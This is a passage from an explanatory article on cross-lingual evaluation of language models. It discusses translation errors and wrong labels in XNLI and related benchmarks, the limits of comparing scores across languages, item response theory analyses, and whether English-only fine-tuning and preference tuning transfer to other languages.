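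Training on translations also has a drawback. On English tests of specific skills, the model trained on Finnish translations was less misled by shared words (77.8% against 67.3%) but much worse at recognising opposites (64.3% against 78.4%). The problem also varies between translated tests. XQuAD's translators worked on each question together with its passage, and training on translated data changed XLM-R's average F1 on that test by at most half a point.

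### Labels that are no longer true

Translation can make the copied label wrong even when the translator makes no mistake. *KorNLI and KorSTS* (2020) gives an example from a Korean version of the English inference data. The English premise contains the word "sir", which implies that the person is a man. The usual Korean equivalent can refer to a man or a woman, so the hypothesis about "the man" no longer follows.

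Ordinary mistakes are more common. In an Urdu item that Agrawal and colleagues found in XNLI, the premise "That was, that was a pretty scary day" became a statement that the day was beautiful, apparently because the translator read "pretty" as an adjective. The hypothesis says the day was relaxing. The label copied from the English is contradiction, but the Urdu sentences don't contradict each other.

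To find out how common this is, Agrawal and colleagues had native speakers relabel 200 random test items in each of English, Hindi and Urdu. Two annotators worked independently and then reviewed their disagreements, and a third settled any that remained. The researchers did the same for English items that Google Translate had translated into Hindi and Urdu.

| Items | Original label recovered |
|---|---|
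| English | 90.5% |
| Hindi, professional translation | 66.5% |
| Hindi, Google Translate | 80% |
| Urdu, professional translation | 60% |
| Urdu, Google Translate | 71% |

The standard errors are 2 to 3.5 points, so the drop from English is far too large to be due to chance. Google Translate's advantage is probably real but less certain, especially for Urdu.

This doesn't mean that 40% of the Urdu labels are wrong, because annotators disagree with the original labels even on untranslated text. In *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), four bilingual annotators relabelled 100 of the English items and matched the original label 71% of the time on average. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that when a hypothesis adds a detail, a meticulous annotator calls it neutral and a more flexible one calls it an entailment. Their annotators also agreed with each other less in Hindi and Urdu, with a Cohen's kappa (where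 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.64 in English, 0.43 in Hindi and 0.37 in Urdu. The lower Hindi and Urdu figures could reflect garbled sentences, less careful annotators, or both.

The comparison with Google Translate is therefore better evidence than the comparison with English, because it holds the language constant, and presumably the annotators' habits too. It suggests that faulty professional translation accounts for at least 11 to 14 of the missing points.

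### How a model can match more labels than native speakers

XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, predicts the label copied from the English original for 74.0% of XNLI's Urdu test items and 77.2% of the Hindi ones. Native speakers chose that label for 60% and 66.5%. XLM-R surely doesn't read Urdu better than people who grew up speaking it, and with 200 items, sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

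The score measures how often a model agrees with the labels that people chose for the English pairs. The model can guess those labels in ways an Urdu reader can't, because it was trained on English pairs labelled by similar crowd workers and learned from them where they drew the line between neutral and entailment, while the Urdu annotators had only three sentences of instructions.

The model can also use clues that survive a bad translation. Crowd workers asked to write a contradiction often add a negation, and Conneau and colleagues found that a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two strongest cues for contradiction in every XNLI language. They cite earlier work in which a program that read only the hypotheses labeled 53% of the English training data correctly, against 33% for guessing. Suppose a pair is labeled "contradiction" and its hypothesis is "He never called", but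 the translator garbles the premise until the two are unrelated. A careful Urdu reader would answer "neutral" and be marked wrong, while a model that associates "never" with contradiction would be marked right.

If 40% of the Urdu labels were false, a model that understood every item would score about 60%, and XLM-R's 74% would have to come partly from such clues. If far fewer are false, the annotators' 60% mostly reflects their own judgment. Both explanations are probably partly true. Comparing XLM-R with the annotators on the same 200 items would show how much each matters, since a model that relies on clues should often match the English label where native speakers reject it. Until someone makes that comparison, we can't treat the human score as a ceiling for Urdu or a higher model score as evidence of better understanding.

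### How much of the gap comes from the translations?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that faulty translations make the transfer gap for low-resource languages look much larger than it is. To show this, they ran the large XLM-R on several versions of the test items. The model, trained on English pairs that the researchers had translated into Spanish and back, scored 89.2% on the English test.

| Language | Professional translation | Google translation from English | Google translation from English and back |
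|---|---|---|---|
| French | 84.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Hindi | 79.6% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| Urdu | 75.6% | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| Swahili | 74.7% | 78.9% | 85.4% |

They report that Swahili's gap shrinks from 14.5 points on the professional translations to 3.8 on the last version, which is English text that Google Translate has translated into Swahili and back. XLM-R is given no Swahili in that test, so the 3.8 points measure how much meaning is lost in translation rather than how well the model handles Swahili. The gap also depends on the translation system, and is 7.3 points with NLLB.

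The Google translation into Swahili is the version to compare with the professional translations. The score on it is 78.9%, and the gap is 10.3 points. With NLLB the gap is 10.1 points, so this result hardly depends on the translation system.

The three versions let us divide the 14.5-point gap. Translating the test into Swahili and back with Google Translate loses 3.8 points. XLM-R loses another 6.5 when it reads the Swahili translation instead of its English back-translation. Google Translate could recover most of the meaning from that Swahili, so this loss is mainly due to XLM-R. The remaining 4.2 points are the difference between XLM-R's scores on Google's translation and on the professional one. For Urdu, the corresponding losses are 3.1, 3.2 and 7.3 points, so more than half the gap depends on who translated the test.

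Even those last figures probably overstate the effect of human error. Machine translation is usually more literal, and a program is more likely than two human translators to translate a word the same way in premise and hypothesis, which preserves the overlap that models use. In French, scores on the two kinds of translation differ by 2.1 points, although relabelling showed almost no loss in the French labels. If literalness adds about two points in every language, errors in the professional translations lower scores by roughly two points in Swahili and five in Urdu. This is only a guess based on one language, but it suggests that the Urdu test needs replacing and that most of the Swahili gap is real.

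Agrawal and colleagues also propose that benchmark builders inspect their human translations when a model does much better on machine translations. This check flagged the Hindi, Urdu and Swahili translations in XNLI, but in PAWS-X it flagged Korean and Chinese, languages with far more text available. Translation quality depends on the translators a project hires as well as on the language.

### Replacing the human translations with machine ones

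Hu and colleagues used machine translation to compare all of XTREME's 40 languages on the same items. They translated the English parts of XNLI and XQuAD and first checked the results in languages that had human translations. On XNLI, mBERT averaged 66.7% on the machine translations and 64.3% on the human ones. On XQuAD, its F1 was lower on the machine translations (59.7) than on the human ones (62.6).

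They describe the XNLI result as an overestimate, but this assumes the human translations are correct. The largest differences were in Urdu (64.5% against 57.2%) and Hindi (65.1% against 58.9%), the two languages in which native speakers later rejected many of the copied labels. For these two languages, the higher score is probably the better estimate. In the other 12 languages, the difference averages 1.7 points.

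Hu and colleagues warn against using machine-translated tests for models trained on machine translations, because those models may have learned to exploit the style of translated text. An mBERT fine-tuned on translated questions scored an average of 4.0 F1 points higher on a machine-translated version of XQuAD than on the human-translated one. Most of the difference came from Thai, where the model scored 79.5 on the machine translation and 36.9 on the human translation.

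Upadhyay and Upadhya (2023), in *XNLI 2.0*, went further and retranslated the training, development and test sets with Google Translate. They had found bad mistakes in XNLI's machine-translated training data, including a Swahili sentence about a broken Walkman that read "My broke my sasa sasa sasa" followed by a string of "up"s. They had also found errors in the human-translated tests. The smaller XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, averaged 73.1% on the original tests and 76.6% on the new ones. Urdu rose most, from 65.0% to 73.7%, followed by Hindi, from 68.6% to 75.1%, while Swahili rose from 65.0% to 68.7%.

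Higher scores on the new tests don't show that Upadhyay and Upadhya's dataset is better or that their model outperforms the original XLM-R, although they claim both. The original model scored 76.2% on the old tests, where theirs scored 73.1%, and a score on an easier test can't show that a model is better. They also didn't have anyone relabel the new items. The Hindi and Urdu versions are probably improvements, because Agrawal and colleagues' annotators recovered more labels from Google's translations, but there is no such evidence for the other 12 languages.

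Machine translation can also make a test worse. *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) translated XNLI into Basque automatically, then paid professionals to correct the translations. The large XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, scored 75.4% on the uncorrected version and 81.1% on the corrected one. The opposite results for Basque and Urdu make sense if the score depends mainly on the quality of the translation, whoever produced it. Post-editing costs more than machine translation alone, but it seems safer for a language that translation systems handle poorly.

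Translation errors also matter for tests of large language models, most of which now rely on machine translation. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined English exam questions, science questions and maths problems that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In one Slovene maths problem, feet had become metres. In a French ethics question, the answer "Wrong" had become *Faux*, which means factually false. They used four language models to mark errors, then compared eight other models' results on items with and without errors. After controlling for whether a model could solve the English original, the chance of a correct answer was 6 to 8 percentage points lower on items with an error.

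The most reliable of the four, GPT-5.2, marked at least one error in 63% of the cases, which implies an average loss of about four points. That estimate is rough, because GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional linguists. The errors hardly affected the ranking of the eight models, so they matter less for choosing the best model in Slovene than for measuring how good it is.

Human experts tend not to check translations in the languages where errors are most likely. *BabelArena* (2026), a test of AI agents in 23 languages, used human experts to rate translations in the seven high-resource languages and a language model to rate the other 16. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark in 61 languages for which experts checked samples in only 15.

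### Writing the test in the language

The alternative is to have speakers write the items themselves. TyDi QA does this, so it contains no translated text. Its question writers hadn't seen the answers, and Hu and colleagues report that its questions share only a third as many words with the passage as XQuAD's do, and half as many as MLQA's. A model therefore gains less from matching words.

TyDi QA uses different questions and passages in each language, so a gap between two languages' scores may come from the test items. Hu and colleagues suggest, for example, that XLM-R's high scores in Finnish and Indonesian may be due to simpler Wikipedia passages in those languages.

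Native tests also tend to be small. Heredia and colleagues added a Basque inference test with 207 premises from recent news and three hypotheses for each. With 621 items, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.6 points. They asked the writers to avoid habits such as using negation for contradictions, and the word for "no" makes up 0.45% of the words in the contradictions, against 1.61% in the translated test. The Basque language and the city of Bilbao also appear far more often in the native test. Fine-tuning on Basque translations of the English data was still better than zero-shot transfer on this test, but by a smaller margin than on the translated one. That agrees with the Spanish experiment, but the two Basque tests also differ in the instructions given to writers, so translation may not be the only cause.

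Whether a native test is worth the expense depends on what it should measure. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 language models ranked on translated and native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The translated test was always MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice exam questions. The paper measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

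| Native test | Agreement with translated MMLU |
|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and medical licensing exams | 0.89 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 |
| Questions about Swedish people and events | 0.51 |

A value of 0.89 means that the two tests put about 94 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order, while 0.51 means about 75. Good models do well on most tests, so some agreement is inevitable. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score helped predict the native one after controlling for each model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. It clearly did for the Swedish exams, only marginally for the Danish tests, and not detectably for the questions about Sweden. The questions about Sweden were also the only ones that required a written answer,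 so the format may explain part of the result.

A translated exam can test medicine and mathematics, which are much the same in Stockholm and Chicago, but it can't test whether a model knows who governs a Swedish city, because the English original has no questions about that. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), a study of Chinese benchmarks, cites related evidence from 2025 that translated tests agree far less with local people's judgments than natively written tests do.

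For developers who need to compare languages, Artetxe and colleagues suggest writing the items in a language other than English, then translating them into English and the rest. This keeps the test parallel without leaving English as the only untranslated version. Translation still affects the scores, though, and XLM-R's 3.5-point advantage in Spanish shows that a gap measured this way can be misleading in the other direction. Using both kinds of test would allow the calculation made above for Spanish. For Swahili, this would take a few hundred premises from Swahili sources, hypotheses written by Swahili speakers and a professional translation into English.

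## Can scores in different languages be compared?

Suppose a model scores 80% on a French test and 70% on a Swahili one. The gap shows that the model is worse at Swahili only if equal scores mean equal ability in both languages. But the Swahili test might be harder or have more wrong labels, and the two scores alone can't show what caused the gap.

### Parallel tests, separate tests and averages

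Parallel tests such as XNLI give the closest comparison because they use the same items in every language. Subject matter therefore can't explain a difference in scores, but translation errors and artifacts can, and so can the grading. XNLI has a fixed answer for each item, but many newer tests ask for written answers and use a language model to grade them. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave such graders the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Average grades for identical content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest grades, while Italian, French and Spanish got some of the lowest, and lower-resource languages tended to get higher grades. If a model did better in French than in Hindi, a test graded this way would make the gap look smaller than it is.

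Other tests use different texts in each language, as XTREME does for part-of-speech tagging, name tagging and two of its question-answering tasks. Hu and colleagues report transfer gaps for these tasks, but warn in a footnote that scores on different test sets aren't directly comparable.

XTREME's part-of-speech tests also range from 47 to 20,436 sentences. If sentences average 20 words and a model tags 70% of them correctly, the standard error is about 1.5 points on the smallest test and less than 0.1 on the largest. The actual standard error on the small test is larger, because mistakes tend to cluster within sentences. Still, a small test size only adds noise, and one noisy score barely changes an average over 33 languages. Differences in the texts matter more. If one language's sentences come from news reports and another's from a grammar book, the scores will differ however many sentences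 there are.

Averaging scores over languages can also hide the languages in which a method does worse. *Average Is Not Enough* (Pikuliak and Šimko, 2023) re-examines published name-tagging results for 41 languages. A method that transferred from several source languages averaged 64.5, while training on a little data in the target language alone averaged 62.1. But transfer did better only in a cluster of mostly related European languages. The non-European languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Tamil, did better without it, as did several European languages written in non-Latin scripts. Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages made up 55% of the sample, so their results dominated the average. A gain of four points in 30 languages and a loss of two in the other 11 would produce the same 2.4-point lead.

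Pikuliak and Šimko picked this case because the bias was unusually clear, and they don't expect most papers to be this skewed. They consider averaging by language family, or sampling a few languages from each, but both require a debatable choice of families. They recommend looking at the results language by language, with related languages placed near each other on a map. That seems right for choosing a method, though benchmarks that rank dozens of models will probably keep using an average.

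An average for one language over several tasks has the same weakness. XTREME tests German on eight of its nine tasks and Yoruba only on name tagging, so Yoruba's average is just its name-tagging score. Task coverage is also uneven in newer benchmarks. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 of them, covering 219 languages. Of these languages, 36% appear in only one benchmark, and low-resource languages are tested on one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for high-resource ones.

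### What the gap and the ratio take for granted

The transfer gap and relative zero-shot ability can give opposite pictures of the same results. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| English score | 90 | 90 |
| Zero-shot score | 80 | 80 |
| In-language model's score | 82 | 95 |
| Transfer gap | 10 | 10 |
| Relative zero-shot ability | 97.6% | 84.2% |

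The model transfers equally well to both languages when measured by the gap, but much better to A when measured by the ratio. The ratio would be more useful to a developer deciding where to pay for annotation, since labelled data would add 2 points in A and 15 in B.

Using the gap to measure transfer loss assumes that a model with perfect transfer would score 90 in every language. That is doubtful for B, where an in-language model scores 95. B's test may be easier than the English one, in which case a score of 80 on it reflects a larger transfer loss than the gap shows.

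Using the ratio assumes that the in-language model is about as good as the encoder allows. Suppose A's in-language model scored only 82 because a poor translation system produced its training data, and good data would have raised it to 92. With the better data, the ratio would drop from 97.6% to 87.0%, although the zero-shot model hasn't changed. In Turc and colleagues' experiments, the weak in-language Urdu model raises mBERT's Hindi-to-Urdu transfer ratio to 102.2%.

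The ratio is also measured from a score of zero, but guessing earns 33.3% on XNLI. XLM's ratio for Swahili is 58.0 / 66.5, or 0.87, while guessing alone would give 0.50. Subtracting the guessing score from both numbers gives 24.7 / 33.2, or 0.74, which is probably a fairer estimate of how much ability carried over.

Wrong labels affect the two measures differently. If 20% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 80%. If the same test has three labels, and both the model's errors and the wrong labels are split evenly between the two incorrect options, a model that answers 80% of items correctly scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%. The table compares the measures with and without the wrong labels, again with an English score of 90.

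| | All labels correct | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 80 | 66 |
| In-language model's score | 90 | 73 |
| Transfer gap | 10 | 24 |
| Relative zero-shot ability | 88.9% | 90.4% |

The gap more than doubles, while the ratio hardly moves, because the false labels lower both of its scores. For a language like Urdu, then, bad test labels distort the gap and bad training data distort the ratio. (A model that uses clues surviving a bad translation can exceed the cap, as XLM-R may have done in Urdu.)

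### Ideas from educational testing

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, have worked with translated tests for decades. They say a test has *measurement invariance* if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly, regardless of their group or the language of the test.

*Item response theory* makes this precise by placing test-takers and items on one scale. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

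$$P = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit, called a logit, higher than the difficulty, and 27% if it is one logit lower.

A test item shows *differential item functioning* if it is harder for one group than for another of the same ability. Suppose a maths problem asks for the value of three dimes and two nickels, and the Swahili translator keeps the coins' names. A Tanzanian pupil who is as good at arithmetic as an American one may get it wrong. Researchers have developed procedures for finding these items and removing them from international school tests such as PISA.

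The classical procedure compares groups matched for ability, and that is difficult with language models. The same models take the test in both languages, and the language itself changes how well they do. Suppose that every model's ability is lower by δ in Swahili. Alternatively, suppose that the models are just as able but translation has made every item harder by δ. The predictions are identical:

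$$\sigma\big((\theta - \delta) - b\big) = \sigma\big(\theta - (b + \delta)\big)$$

Analysis of the answers alone can show whether some items became harder than others, but it cannot distinguish weaker models from a uniformly harder test. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as native speakers checking the items.

Under the Rasch model, a percentage point of accuracy may also represent different amounts of ability at different accuracy levels. Two models with abilities of 3 and 1 logits answer an item of difficulty 0 correctly 95% and 73% of the time. If both lose one logit of ability in Swahili, the stronger model's accuracy drops by 7 points and the weaker model's by 23.

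Measuring losses in percentage points may account for much of XLM-R's apparent advantage over mBERT in transfer. On XNLI, XLM-R's accuracy falls from 88.7% in English to an average of 78.5% in the other languages, and mBERT's falls from 80.8% to 64.3%. XLM-R's loss is 38% smaller in points, but only 10% smaller in logits (0.77 against 0.85). The conversion to logits is crude, since it treats all items as equally hard and ignores guessing. Allowing for guessing makes the difference about 19%. XLM-R is clearly the better model in every language, but it isn't clear that its performance drops much less outside English.

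### Are hard items hard in every language?

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether item properties estimated in one language hold in others. They ran 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 maths word problems in 11 languages. They also ran 103 models on Global MMLU, a set of translated exam questions, using 400 questions in each of seven languages, across six subject areas. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. For each language, and for each subject area in MMLU, they recorded which items each model answered correctly, then fitted three versions of item response theory to the results.

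The Rasch model gives each item only a difficulty. The second version adds a discrimination parameter *a*, which sets how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. The third adds a guessing parameter *c*, the chance that a very weak model answers correctly anyway:

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

They then ranked the items on each property in each language and measured agreement among the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical.

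| Item property | Version of the theory | *W*, MGSM | *W*, MMLU (range over subject areas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Rasch | 0.544 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Difficulty | with discrimination | 0.526 | 0.421–0.642 |
| Difficulty | with discrimination and guessing | 0.519 | 0.520–0.664 |
| Guessing | with discrimination and guessing | 0.408 | 0.365–0.547 |
| Discrimination | with discrimination | 0.185 | 0.134–0.319 |
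| Discrimination | with discrimination and guessing | 0.180 | 0.174–0.275 |

Unrelated rankings in *m* languages give a *W* of about 1/*m* rather than zero, which is 0.09 for MGSM and 0.14 for MMLU. *W* is easier to interpret when converted to the average correlation between pairs of languages, (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1). For MGSM this is 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination, so difficulty carries over moderately well between languages and discrimination hardly at all. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation for discrimination, because when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two random halves, the estimates of discrimination within one language correlated at about 0.6.

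Agreement on difficulty varies between language pairs. For MGSM, German and Russian difficulties correlate at 0.72, French and Swahili at 0.29, and French and Telugu at 0.19. The European languages do contribute something to the overall agreement, since removing the Indo-European languages lowers the average correlation from 0.50 to 0.45, and for MMLU from 0.52 to 0.41. Dhar and colleagues argue that the European languages don't inflate the overall figure, because *W* rises from 0.544 to 0.560 without the Indo-European languages. But that leaves only five languages, and *W* is higher by default when there are fewer.

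One study calls the classical test for differential item functioning "ill-defined" in this setting, because it requires groups of equal ability and language affects how models perform overall. The researchers ran a modified test instead. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, assumed these were equally hard in English and the other language, and used them to align the two scales. Then they tested whether the difficulty of each remaining item had shifted.

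On MGSM, 48.3% of the remaining items differed significantly in difficulty from English. The share ranged from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. The average shift was 1.14 logits, enough to lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to 24%. On MMLU, the share was 21% for Spanish, 27% for Japanese and 69% for Swahili. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular items, which developers could retranslate or remove.

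The anchor test can't distinguish a uniform shift in difficulty from lower ability, because a translation that made every item harder would make the anchors harder too. The reported shares may also be too high for the weakest languages. The test uses the Rasch model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally, and they don't. When ability drops, items that discriminate sharply lose more correct answers than the others, so they seem to have become harder even if their translation is perfect.

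Removing the flagged items could also remove evidence of real weaknesses in the models. An item may be harder in Swahili because the translator made a mistake, or because it contains a Swahili word that models have rarely seen. The score should reflect the second kind of difficulty.

It is also unclear which subjects translate best. Difficulty rankings agree more in science and medicine than in other areas, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to facts and reasoning that don't depend on culture. But their item-by-item test flagged 45.1% of the science and maths questions and only 23.5% of those in the humanities. The two results may differ because questions that vary widely in difficulty can keep their order even after large shifts in difficulty.

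### Changing only the language of the passage

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tried to isolate the effect of language by varying nothing else. A model reads an article in one of 18 languages, then answers questions about it. The questions, the reference answers and the model's answers are always in English, so the model never has to write in the target language. The articles come from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose teams of translators work in languages that most benchmarks leave out, including Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua.

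The main experiment used 150 articles and five models. It scored answers to the more demanding questions by how many words they shared with the reference answer. The average score was 0.456 for English articles and 0.078 lower (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.084) for articles in the 16 target languages, a loss of about 17%. Portuguese, included as a high-resource comparison, was already 0.061 below English. The table gives each model's total gap from English and the part that remains after subtracting the model's loss in Portuguese.

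| Model | Gap from English | Gap from Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 | 0.022 |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the largest gap between English and the target languages, but also the best English score, 0.489. Its average in the target languages is about 0.388, above the five-model average of 0.378. Someone who chose a model for its small gap might therefore get worse answers in Swahili or Nepali.

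Most of the English advantage may come from the scoring. A language model wrote the main set of questions and reference answers from the English articles. A model tested on an English article can repeat its wording, which is likely to match the reference, but a model tested on the Portuguese version has to translate and may choose a synonym, which lowers its score even if the answer is right. Consistent with this, the gap was 0.242 on questions that ask for a detail stated in the text, and only 0.044 on questions about the purpose of the whole article, where exact wording matters less. The gap from Portuguese is better controlled, since a model has to translate in either case, and it averages only 0.016.

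The gap varies widely between languages around that average. Ayacucho Quechua scores 0.059 lower than Portuguese, Aymara 0.048 lower and Fon 0.043 lower, while Swahili scores 0.016 higher. Among the 16 languages with a clear resource classification, those with fewer resources tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of −0.59).

Even 0.043 may understate the loss in Fon. In a small check with 36 questions, four models averaged 0.285 without an article. An English article raised the score by 0.147, a Portuguese one by 0.087 and a Fon one by 0.006. This suggests that the models got almost nothing from the Fon articles and were scoring on what they could guess or already knew. The loss may therefore be larger than the main experiment shows, where Fon's score is 23% below the English one.

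Da Silva and Eicher subtracted one overall average from another instead of comparing answers question by question. This hardly affects the estimate, because nearly all the languages have the same questions, but it can't show whether models fail on the same questions in every language. Human ratings gave partial support. When raters compared two answers by the same model to the same question, they preferred the one based on the higher-resource language in 85 of 138 clear judgments, but when they rated single answers, their agreement was barely above chance.

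The size of the gap also depends on the material. It was 0.152 on questions that the articles' editors had written for readers, about twice the main figure. On another collection of translated texts, with three of the models and simpler questions, it was 0.136. The ranking of the languages was more stable, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two collections on questions of the same type. The claim that models do worse on Fon than on Georgian therefore seems safer than an estimate of how much worse.

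### Which comparisons are safer

Comparing two models on the same test in one language is the safest option. On XNLI's Urdu test, mBERT scores 57.2% and XLM-R 71.7%. Both were tested on the same bad translations and wrong labels, so the 14.5-point lead is good evidence that XLM-R is better at Urdu inference, although neither score shows how good the model is. Wrong labels tend to shrink a lead without reversing it. In the invented example above, with 20% of the labels wrong, a true difference of 10 points became 7. Rankings also change little when many items are removed. When Dhar and colleagues ranked about 100 models on a random half of the MGSM problems, the ranking correlated at about 0.96 with the one from the full set.

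Comparing models by their scores fails when a flaw in the test favours one of them, as machine-translated problems favoured the model fine-tuned for Greek. It also fails when one model's lead is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Comparing the transfer gaps of two models is riskier, because a gap shrinks as scores approach 100%. Researchers choosing a model to use in Swahili can compare the Swahili scores directly. Researchers who want to know which model transfers better should at least check that the same model has the smaller gap in both percentage points and logits.

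A model's scores in two languages on a parallel test are comparable only if native speakers have confirmed the labels in both languages, translation has affected both versions similarly, and the grading treats them alike. XNLI meets these conditions fairly well for French and Spanish, apart from the loss from translation, but badly for Urdu. A parallel test still lets researchers compare answers item by item. Hu and colleagues found that, of the XNLI development items mBERT labelled correctly in English, it also labelled an average of 71.8% correctly in other languages. It makes sense for native speakers to check the remaining 28% first, since each is either a bad item or a real failure of transfer.

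Comparing one model's scores on separate tests in different languages is the weakest option. Interpreting the scores requires at least an in-language model for each language, meaning one trained on labelled data in that language. In XTREME's part-of-speech tagging task, mBERT's zero-shot scores average 71.5, which is 25.5 points below its English score. In-language models average 89.8, so labelled data would recover about 18 points of that gap. The remaining seven or so points could come from harder tests, smaller training sets or a weaker encoder.

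## Does English-only training carry over in large language models?

Developers build large language models such as Llama and Qwen in the same two stages as XLM-R. The second stage, called post-training, is also mostly in English, but it usually teaches broader skills, such as following instructions, giving answers that people prefer, or working through a problem step by step, rather than one labelling task. Developers hope that what the model learns from English examples will also work in Swahili.

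Some researchers still fine-tune large language models only on English and test them in other languages. In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned this way classified whether Wikipedia claims needed a citation. Its accuracy in Uzbek was 64.7% with no Uzbek labels and 72.5% after 500 Uzbek examples. The best result from prompting a much larger model without fine-tuning was 67.2%.

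### What changes when a model writes its answers

Unlike a classifier, a generative model can answer in the wrong language, or in the right language with bad grammar or false facts, so a single accuracy figure does not measure everything that might fail to transfer.

It is also harder to tell what the model saw before the experiment. Google and Facebook disclosed which text collections they used to pretrain mBERT and XLM-R. Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared encoders with generative models in *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models*. To their knowledge, the encoders' training text didn't contain the test items, but they couldn't say the same of some of the generative models, whose developers don't fully disclose their data. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge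 (2026) list MGSM, the translated maths problems that many of these studies use, among the benchmarks that are not free of contamination, meaning that models may have trained on the items.

"Zero-shot" therefore describes only the last stage of training. A model that gets no Swahili examples in post-training may still have been pretrained on Swahili exercises with their answers, and outsiders can't check. Even pretraining data described as English contains other languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute LLaMA-2's ability to answer in French, Portuguese and Russian to the stray foreign text that gets into any large collection of English web pages.

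Researchers can limit the problem by reporting how much post-training changes a score, since a leaked item may have raised the score before post-training. They can also generate new problems with a program, so that the exact items can't have appeared anywhere.

### Following instructions

In Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiments, fluency transferred better than factual accuracy. On the raters' scale from 0 to 2, the LLaMA-2 model trained on 15,000 English instructions averaged 2.00 for fluency in English and 1.81 in the other three languages. Its factual accuracy fell further, from 1.80 to 1.46. The model could explain the rules of games popular in the United States when asked in English, but often made them up in the other languages.

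Adding machine translations of the instructions into the three target languages made the model answer in the right language slightly more often. But it lowered average helpfulness in those languages from 1.35 to 1.09 and factual accuracy from 1.46 to 1.24. These differences are rough because the raters saw only 30 instructions per language, but GPT-3.5 ratings on 113 instructions also favoured English-only training on both measures.

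Translated data did much better in a larger study of tasks with checkable answers. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, trained Qwen and Gemma models with up to eight billion parameters on maths problems and on API calling, where the model must produce the exact command that makes software do what the user asked. They did 220 training runs with different mixtures of languages, using the same problems in each language. The table gives the median change in accuracy from adding one language to English.

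| Tested on | API calling | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 |
| Other non-English languages | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 |

The gain in English is the surprising one, because the second language added no new problems. But it doubled the number of training examples, and Dhaliwal and colleagues didn't hold the total amount of training fixed. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its average accuracy over the languages in its mixture, so they chose the English-only models' checkpoints by English accuracy alone. That is a poor way to pick a checkpoint for other languages, and it may explain some of the two-language models' advantage outside English.

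For Spanish and Japanese, training on many other languages could replace training on the target language. With the two largest models, training on nine languages that excluded the target did at least as well as training on English plus the target in every comparison. For the low-resource languages, Bengali and Swahili, training on the nine languages matched direct training in 62.5% of comparisons and never beat it.

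### Preferences learned in English

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. To avoid asking people to judge every pair, developers often use a *reward model*, a second network trained on earlier human judgments to score answers. Most of those judgments are of English answers.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested whether a reward model trained on English preferences can rank answers in other languages. They machine-translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had a model write 64 answers to each prompt. The reward model scored the answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one.

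The method only needs the reward model to rank answers correctly within each language. If the model scored every Danish answer three points too low, the Danish pairs would still be the same.

EuroLLM is a European model with nine billion parameters. Joint preference tuning on all seven languages changed its average scores on structured tasks by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, depending on the language. Ordinary fine-tuning on the translated answers lowered them by 3.8 to 9.9 points. On open-ended prompts, a language model acting as judge preferred the preference-tuned model to the original in 54% to 58% of comparisons. When tuned on one language at a time, EuroLLM also beat its original version in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh.

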